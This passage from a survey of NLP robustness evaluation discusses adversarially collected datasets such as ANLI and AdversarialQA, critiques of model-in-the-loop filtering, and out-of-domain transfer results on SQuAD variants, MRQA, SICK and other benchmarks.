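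The share of verified errors fell by more than half between the first and second rounds, so the models had become harder to beat. It rose slightly in the third round because of the new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell again, to 6.9%.

Nie and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
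| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 86.7% |
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% | 86.0% |
| XLNet | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% | 89.6% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% | 90.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

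BERT scored zero in the first round because that test set contains only items it had already got wrong, so the score doesn't measure its ability. Random guessing would get a third right. The scores of models that weren't used to select a round's items are more informative, and most of them are also low.

The writers largely avoided the cues found in older datasets. A hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 62.0% on MNLI but only 29–33% on the three rounds of ANLI.

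However, ANLI's hypotheses also contain cues to the labels. When Nie and colleagues included ANLI's training data, the hypothesis-only model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. They describe this as slightly above chance, which is an understatement. In the second and third rounds, RoBERTa given both premise and hypothesis scored only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher. It apparently learned little from the premises of those rounds that helped it with new items.

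Some of the test pairs come from writers whose work does not appear in the training data. Models trained on all the data scored 3 to 5 points lower on these pairs than on the whole test set. This difference suggests the models learned something about individual writers' habits, though Nie and colleagues call it negligible.

### How the model in the loop affects difficulty

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method for question answering and varied the strength of the model. Its dataset, AdversarialQA, has three parts, each with 10,000 training, 1,000 development and 1,000 test questions about SQuAD's Wikipedia passages. Crowdworkers wrote one part to defeat BiDAF, one to defeat BERT-large and one to defeat RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD 1.1.

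The writer asked a question and highlighted the answer, and the model gave its own answer. If the token F1 between the two answers was above 40%, the model won and the writer had to try again. This threshold stops a writer from winning on a small difference in where the answer starts or ends, such as "New York" against "New York City". Three other people then tried to answer each development and test question, and Bartolo and colleagues discarded any question that none of the three answered as the writer had.

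The table shows how people and newly trained copies of the three models did on the test questions. All the models were trained only on SQuAD.

| Questions written against | Attempts that beat the model | Human F1 | BiDAF F1 | BERT F1 | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (SQuAD) | – | – | 70.1 | 86.9 | 86.3 |
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 78.5 | 21.3 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 76.9 | 17.3 | 35.9 | 43.5 |
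| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 73.7 | 16.8 | 28.9 | 26.7 |

Questions written against stronger models were harder for people as well as models. But human F1 fell by only 4.8 points from the BiDAF part to the RoBERTa part, while BERT's fell by 31.6. Human scores would have fallen somewhat more without the filtering, which removed 12% of the questions written against BiDAF and 17% of those written against RoBERTa.

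The questions also became less like SQuAD's. The longest sequence of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in the questions written against RoBERTa, so simple matching helps less. This change also made the questions less useful as training data for SQuAD. RoBERTa scored 82.8 F1 on SQuAD after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions, but 80.0 after training on the questions written against BiDAF and 72.1 after training on those written against RoBERTa.

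A test set written against a weak model can become outdated. After training on SQuAD and all three parts of AdversarialQA, RoBERTa scored 74.1 F1 on the part written against BiDAF, less than five points below human performance. On the part written against RoBERTa, it scored 52.7, which is 21 points below human performance.

### Automatic edits that change the right answer

Human writers are slow and expensive, while a program can alter thousands of existing items until a model gets them wrong. But an edit that changes the model's answer may also change the correct answer. Suppose the premise is "The hotel is next to the station" and the hypothesis is "The hotel is close to the station". A program that replaces "close" with its listed synonym "shut" turns a clear entailment into nonsense. If the item keeps its old label, the test counts a reasonable answer as an error.

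Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, measured how often test items keep their original label after being altered to fool models. They applied 14 attack methods to five GLUE tasks, including MNLI and QNLI. Some methods introduce typos such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", some swap in similar words, and others rephrase a sentence or add irrelevant text. Five people then labelled the altered items, and at least four of the five chose the original label for only about 10% of them. The vote counts for ordinary MNLI pairs imply that roughly 80% would pass a similar test.

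AdvGLUE, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, keeps only items that passed human checks, 4,978 in all. It also includes some items from ANLI, Adversarial SQuAD, CheckList and the NLI stress tests. ELECTRA-large averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE. Because of the human checks, bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the drop. But for the word-level attacks, Wang and colleagues also kept only items that BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa ensemble got wrong, so 41.69 is not an estimate of how often ordinary typos or rewordings would cause an error.

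Scores on automatically altered data are much less trustworthy without such checks. Gupta and colleagues argue that papers have exaggerated how well these attacks work and that simple defences can stop many of them.

### Whether model failure makes a good test

Samuel Bowman, who helped create SNLI and MNLI, is among the critics of this approach. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) accept that standard benchmarks contain artifacts and are saturated, but argue that collecting items on which models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient to create a useful benchmark".

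One of their reasons is that this method can leave some skills untested. If the model in the loop already handles negation well, few negation items will remain in the test, even though the task requires understanding negation. A later model that is bad at negation could then score well.

They also argue that the method rewards models for being different rather than better. For example, if the model used for filtering gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, those 100 become the test set.

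| | Errors in the full pool | Accuracy on the full pool | Errors in the test set | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 92% | 60 | 40% |
| Model B | 120 | 88% | 40 | 60% |

Model A is better at the task, but model B wins on the filtered set because most of its errors are on items that the filter removed. In general, if g is the model used for filtering, the score of another model f on the filtered set is

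$$P(f \text{ right} \mid g \text{ wrong}) = 1 - \frac{P(f \text{ wrong and } g \text{ wrong})}{P(g \text{ wrong})}$$

This depends on how many errors f makes and how many of them g shares. The formula applies only loosely to ANLI and AdversarialQA, because their writers created new items instead of choosing them from a fixed pool, but shared errors still affect scores on these datasets.

Defenders of the method reply that ordinary crowdsourcing has its own selection problem, since it produces many easy items that models can solve with shortcuts. Nie and colleagues argue that if a model relies on a bias, people will find items that expose it, and researchers can add these to the next round's training data. They also expect the benchmark to stay useful longer, because researchers can collect another round if models master the existing ones. Bartolo and colleagues found that their adversarial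 questions were more varied than SQuAD's and more often required paraphrase, comparison or several steps of inference.

Nie and colleagues also have evidence that models can learn the general task from ANLI's data. RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 86.3% on MNLI, about the same as BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. This is weaker evidence about the test sets, because the training data include the many pairs that the model in the loop got right. In the NLI stress tests, adding ANLI to the older training datasets raised RoBERTa's score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% but had almost no effect on negation and word overlap. The gain is consistent with the content of ANLI's early rounds, where Nie and colleagues found numerical or quantitative reasoning in more than 30% of the pairs they inspected. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference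 Dataset*, later labelled the inference types in all three development sets by hand, so that researchers can report results for each type separately.

The argument about difficulty is stronger than Bowman and Dahl's criticism might suggest, because harder items help meet one of their own requirements for a good benchmark, enough statistical power to tell good models apart. They note that detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimate that a test set of 500,000 NLI pairs with ten labels each would cost more than a million dollars. A harder set can separate strong models with a few thousand items.

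Test items can be made harder without relying on model failures, and Bowman and Dahl prefer to improve the data directly. They suggest having experts add missing cases, as in contrast sets, or paying crowdworkers extra to avoid overused words. They also see a use for contests that compare how hard it is to find valid errors in different systems. The verified error rates from ANLI's three rounds come close to measuring this, although the writers and passages changed between rounds. These rates count the items the model answered correctly, which accuracy on the resulting test set leaves out.

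Adversarial test sets are good evidence that a model has particular weaknesses, because a verified error is real no matter how the writer found it. They are much poorer evidence about which of two models is better.

### Unfairness to the model used for collection

If writers find weaknesses peculiar to one model, the test will be unfairly hard for that model and others like it. The unfairness depends partly on how freely the method can exploit that model. Jia and Liang also tried AddAny, which searches for ten words that lower a model's score, even if they make no sense. The single Match-LSTM model scored 7.6 F1 when the words were chosen against it, but 58.4 when they were chosen against the single BiDAF model. With AddSent's grammatical sentences, the corresponding scores were 27.3 and 32.7, so most of the difficulty remained when the sentences were chosen against BiDAF.

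Even retraining the same model with a different random seed changes its score somewhat. The RoBERTa model used to collect AdversarialQA got no exact matches on the test questions written against it, by design. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained it on the same data, changing only the random initial weights and the order of examples, it averaged 16.1% exact match on those questions. Some of the questions had therefore exploited chance weaknesses from one training run. In ANLI's later rounds, writers faced models picked at random from a set of RoBERTa models, which makes exploiting such weaknesses less likely but does not remove weaknesses that RoBERTa models share.

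Both datasets show signs of these shared weaknesses. In AdversarialQA, RoBERTa beat BERT by 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT and lost to it by 2.2 points on those written against RoBERTa. In ANLI, RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI beat BERT by 4.1 points on MNLI but lost to it by 3.5 and 6.7 points on the two rounds written against RoBERTa models. With 1,000 to 1,200 items per round, the 3.5-point difference could be due to chance, but the 6.7-point difference is unlikely to be. The sets were still difficult for models other than their targets, so unfairness explains only part of the low scores.

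Phang, Chen and colleagues tested the problem more systematically in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) by filtering existing data with 18 different models. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the items, deletes the items these classifiers usually get right, and repeats. Most models scored 80–90% on MNLI's full development set. When they filtered it with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%.

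Filtering also changed the models' ranking. When tested on data filtered with the same pretrained model, all but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose. Even without these cases, rankings varied from one filter to another, partly because scores on the most strongly filtered MNLI data were all between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could change a model's rank.

The items that remained also had lower agreement among MNLI's original annotators, and agreement fell further as the filter got stronger. Strong models make relatively few clear mistakes, so choosing items they get wrong tends to pick out items with debatable labels. Having other people check the labels, as in ANLI, reduces this problem. An expert who inspected 500 pairs from each round of ANLI found only 3–4% ambiguous or debatable.

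Phang and colleagues also ran their models on ANLI and AdversarialQA and found that the models used to create those datasets were at a similar disadvantage. They consider these results inconclusive because only two of their 18 models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, had been used this way. They advise testing a wide range of models and never judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model that helped create it.

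### Scores since 2023

By 2023, larger models had recovered much of the loss on Adversarial SQuAD. Among fine-tuned models that scored at least 85 F1 on in-domain data, Gupta and colleagues found best scores of 84.1 on AddSent and 85.0 on AddOneSent, each about nine points below the same model's in-domain score. The two scores are suspiciously close, since AddSent is meant to find the worst sentence for each model. Gupta and colleagues may have used ready-made passages with sentences chosen against older models, in which case a new search for the worst sentences would probably produce lower scores.

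ANLI remained harder, with best scores in the same study of 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on its three rounds. These models had no training on ANLI, and they did about as well as RoBERTa-large did in 2019 with ANLI's training data.

Prompted language models have since done considerably better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give these average accuracies over the three rounds in 2026:

| Model | ANLI accuracy |
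|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa-large (fine-tuned on ANLI and other NLI data) | 56.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

These models could probably score higher, since all the language models except Grok 4.7 had to answer without reasoning first. Grok 4.7's score comes from a smaller sample, and the list has no models from Anthropic or Google. The scores span 26 points, so ANLI still separates current models seven years after its release. The people who wrote its items never worked against any of these language models, so the unfairness that affected RoBERTa is less of a concern when comparing them.

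## Out-of-domain datasets drawn from other sources

Out-of-domain datasets are not built by selecting examples that a model got wrong, so they mostly avoid the selection problems of ANLI and AdversarialQA. But they usually differ from the training data in several ways at once, which makes results harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues produced the easiest results to interpret because they kept SQuAD's procedure and changed only the text.

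### SQuAD questions about newspapers, Reddit posts and product reviews

Miller and colleagues kept SQuAD's instructions, interface, time per task, worker qualifications and pay, adjusted for inflation. For the new Wikipedia set, they drew articles at random from the list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, leaving out any in its training or development sets. They used the articles' text from around June 2016, when SQuAD was released. They also matched the length of all the new passages to SQuAD's, which meant joining some short *New York Times* paragraphs.

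The new questions look much like SQuAD's. One newspaper passage contains "Robert F. Kennedy's family: 11 kids", and the question is how many kids he had.

To set a human baseline, three of the researchers practised on 500 SQuAD training questions, comparing their answers with the reference answers. They then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set. They averaged 95.1 F1 on SQuAD's development set, about four points above the leaderboard's human baseline, so practice with the dataset's conventions probably helps.

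The table shows how far scores fell from the original SQuAD. The model figures are averages over the leaderboard models.

| New test set | Source of passages | Questions | Model drop, F1 | Model drop, exact match | Human drop, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 48 articles | 7,938 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 797 articles from 2015 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 1,969 posts from January 2016 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
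| Amazon | 1,909 reviews of home and kitchen products | 9,885 | 17.4 | 24.8 | 3.0 |

Models scored only slightly lower on the new Wikipedia questions, which is evidence that they had not overfitted to SQuAD's hidden test set despite years of competition. Researchers had finished the models before these questions existed, so nobody could have tuned a model to them.

Stronger and mostly newer models lost more on the fresh Wikipedia set than older ones did. XLNet lost 2.7 points, while a version of BiDAF lost 0.7. A more likely explanation than overfitting is that the new reference answers contain slightly more errors, which limits the score of any nearly perfect reader. Human readers, who had no leaderboard to overfit to, started from the same score as XLNet and also lost 2.7 points. When Miller and colleagues removed faulty questions and answers by hand, models scored 0.86 points higher on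 the cleaned subset.

Comparing development scores with test scores can also detect real leakage. On a plot of the two, only three models were far from the trend, and all three had been trained on the development set.

### Why Reddit and Amazon are harder for models

The fresh Wikipedia set is a better baseline for the other three sets than the original SQuAD, because all four came from the same collection effort. Models scored about 2 points lower on the *New York Times* than on fresh Wikipedia, 12.5 lower on Reddit and 16 lower on Amazon. People scored 2.6 points higher on the *New York Times* than on fresh Wikipedia, and at most 0.3 points lower on Reddit and Amazon. People found the Reddit and Amazon questions about as easy as the Wikipedia ones, so ambiguous questions and bad reference answers cannot explain most of the models' losses.

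These F1 scores show how individual models did:

| Reader | Original SQuAD | Fresh Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 80.1 | 64.1 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

Models that did better on SQuAD generally did better on Amazon too, and the relationship was close to linear. But XLNet and the variant XLNet-123, which were only 0.2 points apart on SQuAD, were 4 points apart on Amazon. XLNet also lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 points of exact match on the *New York Times*, far more than similar models. The larger drop in exact match suggests that it often found the right part of the passage but marked the wrong boundaries. Miller and colleagues suspected that the newspaper's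 punctuation characters were the cause, but replacing those characters did not remove the drop.

They then tested whether the new sets simply contain more questions of the kinds that models find difficult. For this they sorted questions into categories, such as answers that are dates or names of people, and predicted each model's score on a new set as

$$\hat{F} = \sum_c w_c F_c$$

where F_c is the model's F1 on SQuAD questions in category c and w_c is the share of new questions in that category. If the mix of questions explained the drop, the prediction would be close to the real score.

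The models lost an average of 14.0 points on Reddit, but the mix of answer types predicted a loss of only 2–3 points, and differences in syntax between question and passage predicted 1.9. The kind of reasoning required predicted almost none of the loss, which is surprising because 20.3% of the sampled Reddit questions need world knowledge to connect their wording to the passage, compared with 8.3% in SQuAD. The models evidently did worse on Reddit even with questions of the same kind.

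Miller and colleagues do not settle the cause. Newspaper articles are edited prose, like Wikipedia, whereas posts and reviews are often informal and loosely organised, so the style of the passages may matter more than the type of question, though the experiment does not test this directly.

### MRQA and its eighteen datasets

Most question-answering datasets differ from SQuAD in more than their text. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, describe a competition to build a system that works on many such datasets. MRQA stands for Machine Reading for Question Answering. The organisers converted 18 English datasets to one format, and ten teams trained systems on these six:

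| Training dataset | Text | Origin of questions | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers reading the passage | 86,588 |
| NewsQA | CNN articles | Crowdworkers who saw only the headline and summary | 74,160 |
| TriviaQA | Web pages found with Bing | Trivia and quiz-league websites | 61,688 |
| SearchQA | Snippets found with Google | The television quiz *Jeopardy!* | 117,384 |
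| HotpotQA | Pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs | Crowdworkers asked to combine facts | 72,928 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | Searches that people typed into Google | 104,071 |

The other 12 datasets were for testing. For six of them, the teams received some development questions, which they could use to compare systems but not to train them. The teams did not know which datasets the remaining six were.

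In the common format, every answer is a span of the passage. When a passage consisted of several documents, the organisers joined them and cut off the text after 800 tokens (words or punctuation marks). They kept a multiple-choice question only if its correct answer appeared in the passage, and they removed the other options. They also dropped questions that made no sense without the options, such as those beginning "which of the following". They excluded unanswerable questions because they could not generate good ones for datasets that lacked them.

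The ranking used the average F1 over the 12 test datasets, weighting each equally even though most had about 1,500 test questions and two had only about 220.

Fisch and colleagues' baseline was BERT fine-tuned on a mixture of up to 75,000 questions from each training dataset. BERT can process only 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer passages into overlapping pieces and took the highest-scoring answer from any piece. The winning system, Baidu's D-Net, combined a model based on XLNet with one based on ERNIE 2.0, another pretrained language model.

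| System | Training datasets (development questions) | Six datasets with development data | Six hidden datasets | All 12 test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | 84.1 | 68.9 | 76.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | 82.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| BERT-large baseline | 76.3 | 57.4 | 66.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT-base baseline | 74.7 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 58.5 |

Systems that did well on the training datasets also did well on the out-of-domain ones. Access to development questions seems to have given the teams little advantage, since D-Net beat BERT-large by 11.5 points on the datasets with development data and by 10.0 on the hidden ones. All the systems scored higher on the hidden datasets, so these were probably easier.

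### How the held-out datasets differ from SQuAD

The table describes the six datasets for which teams had development questions and gives F1 on their test questions.

| Dataset | Text source | Question origin | What changes from SQuAD | BERT-large | D-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Abstracts of biomedical articles | Biomedical experts | Technical vocabulary, and questions written independently of the passage | 66.6 | 75.3 |
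| DROP | Wikipedia | Crowdworkers reading the passage | Questions about quantities, often requiring comparison or arithmetic | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| DuoRC | Film plots from IMDb | Crowdworkers who read Wikipedia's plot of the same film | Different wording in question and passage, and passages about five times as long | 55.1 | 66.6 |
| RACE | English exams for high-school students in China | Exam writers | Exam questions that originally had answer options | 41.4 | 53.5 |
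| RelationExtraction | Wikipedia sentences | Templates such as "Where was x educated at?" | Automatically generated questions and very short passages | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| TextbookQA | Middle-school science textbooks | Subject experts | Long lessons, and questions that originally had answer options | 53.2 | 67.6 |

The skill a question requires can evidently affect scores more than the passage's subject or its similarity to Wikipedia. DROP uses Wikipedia passages and crowdworkers, as SQuAD does, yet BERT-large scored 23 points lower on it than on biomedical abstracts.

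Low scores on RACE are harder to interpret. Without its multiple-choice options, an exam question can have several good answers in the passage, but only the original one counts as correct. Fisch and colleagues checked random examples from such datasets by hand but report no human scores for the converted versions.

The hidden datasets were just as varied. BioProcess has questions about a biology textbook, MCTest uses children's stories written by crowdworkers, and QAST uses transcripts of lectures on speech and language processing. In QAMR, crowdworkers wrote questions about single Wikipedia sentences. ComplexWebQuestions requires combining several facts from web snippets, and TREC pairs Wikipedia text with factual questions from competitions held in 1999–2002. BERT-large scored 80.8 F1 on QAST but 53.6 on TREC.

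Fisch and colleagues also tested whether a little training on the target data would remove the problem. If a few hundred or thousand examples restore a model's performance, its training data probably lacked variety, and the model itself may be capable of the task. They fine-tuned BERT-large separately on each of the six datasets in the table, using the 674 to 2,948 development questions in each. Its average F1 rose by 4.6 points, but D-Net still did better on five of the six without any training on the target data. BERT-large caught up only on RelationExtraction, which covers a limited number of relations, so a few examples can teach a model much of what it needs.

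### Training on SQuAD alone

In *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment*, Chen and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base only on SQuAD 1.1 and tested it on MRQA's versions of four other datasets. Their results show how well training on SQuAD alone transfers, which MRQA's own scores cannot show because its systems were trained on six datasets. They excluded HotpotQA and DROP, which they considered too different from SQuAD for realistic transfer.

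| Test data | BERT trained on SQuAD, F1 | Chen and Durrett's model, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| Natural Questions | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| BioASQ | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| NewsQA | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| TextbookQA | 25.3 | 38.4 |

One model breaks the question into parts, such as a verb and its subject, and must match each part to one in the passage before choosing an answer. This made it somewhat worse on SQuAD but better on three of the four other datasets, although the differences are small except on TextbookQA.

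MRQA's BERT-base scored 60.8 on BioASQ and 52.0 on TextbookQA, so training on six datasets appears to help a great deal. However, part of the difference on TextbookQA may come from how Chen and Durrett processed the data. They cut each passage to 512 tokens, while TextbookQA passages in MRQA average 657, so no model could find an answer that came after the cut. They also counted only questions that contain a question word such as "who" or "when" and that their language-analysis program could parse.

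Miller and colleagues ran five MRQA systems on their new test sets and found less consistent benefits from training on varied data. Delphi scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained only on SQuAD, and clearly higher than its SQuAD score would predict. Many of the systems showed little or no improvement over that prediction. All of them scored well below the human readers.

The choice of training data also mattered in the competition. Delphi's developers found that models trained on the two quiz datasets, TriviaQA and SearchQA, transferred poorly, and that using fewer of their questions improved the overall result. Another team, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that each of the six datasets with development data resembled one or two of the training datasets. Much of the benefit of varied training may come from including a dataset similar to the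 test data. Researchers have since reused MRQA's split of training and test datasets to compare training methods, including prompt tuning, which trains a short input prefix and leaves the model unchanged.

Miller and colleagues criticise such comparisons because too many things change at once, including how hard the questions are for people. They note that human F1 differs by about 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. If a model scores 25 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD, a substantial part of the loss may therefore come from questions on which people also disagree. MRQA is a good test of whether one system can handle many kinds of question, but it is poorly suited to finding out why the system fails on any of them.

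### From MNLI and SNLI to SICK

NLI has fewer controlled comparisons like those on SQuAD, but researchers can compare datasets that share some features and differ in others. In 2018, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained six models on SNLI, MNLI or both, and tested them on SNLI, MNLI's matched development set and SICK.

BiLSTM-max and HBMP convert each sentence to a vector separately, then compare the two vectors. ESIM compares the words of the two sentences directly, and KIM does the same with the help of WordNet, a database of word relations such as synonyms and antonyms. ESIM with ELMo uses word representations from a pretrained language model. The sixth model is BERT-base.

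| Model | SNLI → SNLI | SNLI → MNLI | SNLI → SICK | MNLI → MNLI | MNLI → SNLI | MNLI → SICK | Both → SNLI | Both → SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.1 | 86.1 | 54.5 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 54.1 | 86.1 | 55.0 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 47.9 | 87.5 | 54.5 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 77.3 | 68.5 | 50.9 | 86.2 | 54.6 |
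| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 51.4 | 88.8 | 57.1 |
| BERT-base | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 | 84.0 | 80.4 | 55.0 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

The arrows point from the training data to the test data, and the scores are accuracies in per cent. On average, a model lost 24.9 points when the test data came from another dataset.

SNLI and SICK use similar text, mostly captions of everyday scenes, but their makers produced the sentence pairs in different ways. SNLI and MNLI have different text but nearly the same annotation procedure. All six models trained on SNLI did better on MNLI than on SICK, BERT by nearly 19 points. The way a dataset is made, including how contradiction is defined, seems to matter more here than its subject.

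About 57% of SICK's pairs are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would beat every model trained only on MNLI and match the best model trained only on SNLI. Adding MNLI's training data to SNLI's raised BERT's SICK score by only 2.2 points.

Some of BERT's errors on SICK reflect the dataset's narrower definition of contradiction, as with the cowboy and the cowgirl. Others are harder to defend. For example, after training on MNLI, BERT labelled a pair of sentences as neutral when the only difference was that one said "A tan dog" and the other said "A dog with a tan coat".

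KIM was the most robust model in an earlier test called Breaking NLI, in which the hypothesis differs from the premise by at most one word. Its knowledge of word relations helped there, but its performance dropped about as much as that of the other models when the dataset changed. A model can therefore do well on a test of one skill and still perform poorly on a new dataset.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also conclude that training on several genres helps, because models lost less from MNLI to SNLI than from SNLI to MNLI. BERT lost 3.6 points in one direction and 14.9 in the other. But SNLI is the easier dataset, so it is fairer to compare each transferred model with the same architecture trained on the target dataset:

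| Model | Points below an SNLI-trained model on SNLI, after training on MNLI | Points below an MNLI-trained model on MNLI, after training on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 22.3 | 17.4 |
| HBMP | 21.3 | 16.9 |
| ESIM | 21.6 | 17.6 |
| KIM | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 19.5 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 10.0 | 8.5 |

By this measure, all six models transferred slightly better from SNLI to MNLI than from MNLI to SNLI. MNLI appears to be better training data only because SNLI is an easier test. BERT's advantage over the older models is much clearer, since it lost about half as much as they did in either direction.

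### SciTail, RTE and CommitmentBank

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested only datasets with three labels, but researchers also use three other common targets for models trained on MNLI or SNLI.

| Dataset | Premises | Hypotheses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | Sentences from the web | Science exam questions rewritten as statements with their answers | Entailment, neutral |
| RTE | Mainly news and Wikipedia | Statements prepared for a series of competitions on textual entailment | Entailment, non-entailment |
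| CommitmentBank | News, fiction and conversation | Clauses taken from the premises | Entailment, neutral, contradiction |

Tushar Khot and colleagues released SciTail in 2018. Its hypotheses come from exam questions and their answers, so "Which organ pumps blood?" would become "The heart pumps blood". Annotators then judged whether a sentence from the web supported the hypothesis. Nobody wrote a hypothesis to fit a label, so patterns a model has learned from how MNLI's annotators wrote are less likely to help it on SciTail.

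RTE is part of GLUE, but a good RTE score is not necessarily evidence of zero-shot transfer. RoBERTa, for example, was fine-tuned on MNLI and then on RTE's own training data. This shows that MNLI is useful preparation for RTE, but it doesn't show that an MNLI model can do RTE without further training.

CommitmentBank tests whether the writer or speaker of a sentence is committed to the truth of a clause inside it. For example, "I don't think the bridge is safe" contains the clause "the bridge is safe", but the speaker rejects it. A model relying on the constituent heuristic, which HANS tests, would predict entailment here. CommitmentBank can expose the same shortcut as HANS with sentences that people wrote for other purposes.

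RTE and CommitmentBank are small. RTE's development set has 277 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.4 points. In zero-shot transfer, evaluators can also test on the target's training pairs, because the model has not trained on them. This would reduce the standard error for RTE to about 0.8 points. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis likewise used all 9,840 pairs of SICK.

### An audit of 101 train–test pairings

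Some of these transfer problems had become much smaller by 2023. Gupta and colleagues examined 177 natural language processing papers from 2020–2022 to find which pairs of training and test data researchers used to study robustness. They kept 13 training datasets that appeared in at least four papers, which gave 101 pairings across six kinds of task. They fine-tuned their 19 models on these datasets and averaged three runs for all but the largest.

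They considered a pairing largely solved if at least one model scored above 90% in-domain and lost no more than 3 points out-of-domain. Fourteen pairings met this standard. At least half of these are in sentiment classification (deciding whether a text such as a review is positive or negative), and none is in reading comprehension.

The table gives some of the results. SNLI to MNLI, with a drop of 3.3 points, and Yelp to IMDB, with a drop of 3.8, narrowly missed the standard, while the two question-answering pairings missed it by far more. The question-answering scores are F1 scores from the model that did best on the test data.

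| Training data | Test data | Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) | T5-11B | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| SST-2 | IMDB (film reviews) | T5-11B | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| IMDB | Amazon reviews | RoBERTa-large | 92.4 | 94.9 |
| Yelp | IMDB | T5-3B | 98.6 | 94.8 |
| MNLI | SNLI | T5-11B | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| SNLI | MNLI mismatched | T5-3B | 92.2 | 88.9 |
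| SQuAD | NewsQA | Best of the 19 | 91.5 | 66.6 |
| SQuAD | Natural Questions | Best of the 19 | 92.9 | 66.5 |

The improvement in transfer from MNLI to SNLI is real, because it also appears in the fairer comparison with a model trained on SNLI. T5-11B scored 92.1% on SNLI after training on SNLI, only 2 points more than after training on MNLI. For BERT-base in 2018, the gap was 10 points.

The result for transfer from SNLI to MNLI is less convincing. T5's developers had already trained it on several labelled tasks, including MNLI, before Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on SNLI, so its MNLI score does not strictly measure zero-shot transfer.

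The count of 14 is also only a rough measure of robustness. A limit of 3.5 points instead of 3 would have admitted at least four more pairings, including SNLI to MNLI. Some of the 14 are small parts of diagnostic sets, such as sentence pairs with double negation. Among the NLI pairings that passed, only MNLI to SNLI involves a complete dataset from another source. A pairing passes if just one of the 19 models loses no more than 3 points, so a typical model may still lose more.

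Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers study robustness with harder pairings instead of the solved ones. For models trained on MNLI, they suggest Dialogue NLI, which uses sentences from conversations. These models still do poorly on it.

Question answering remained much harder. The table below gives the best result for models trained on SQuAD on each test set that Gupta and colleagues classed as a challenge, except Adversarial SQuAD.

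| Test data for SQuAD models | Best F1 | Drop from the same model's SQuAD score |
|---|---|---|
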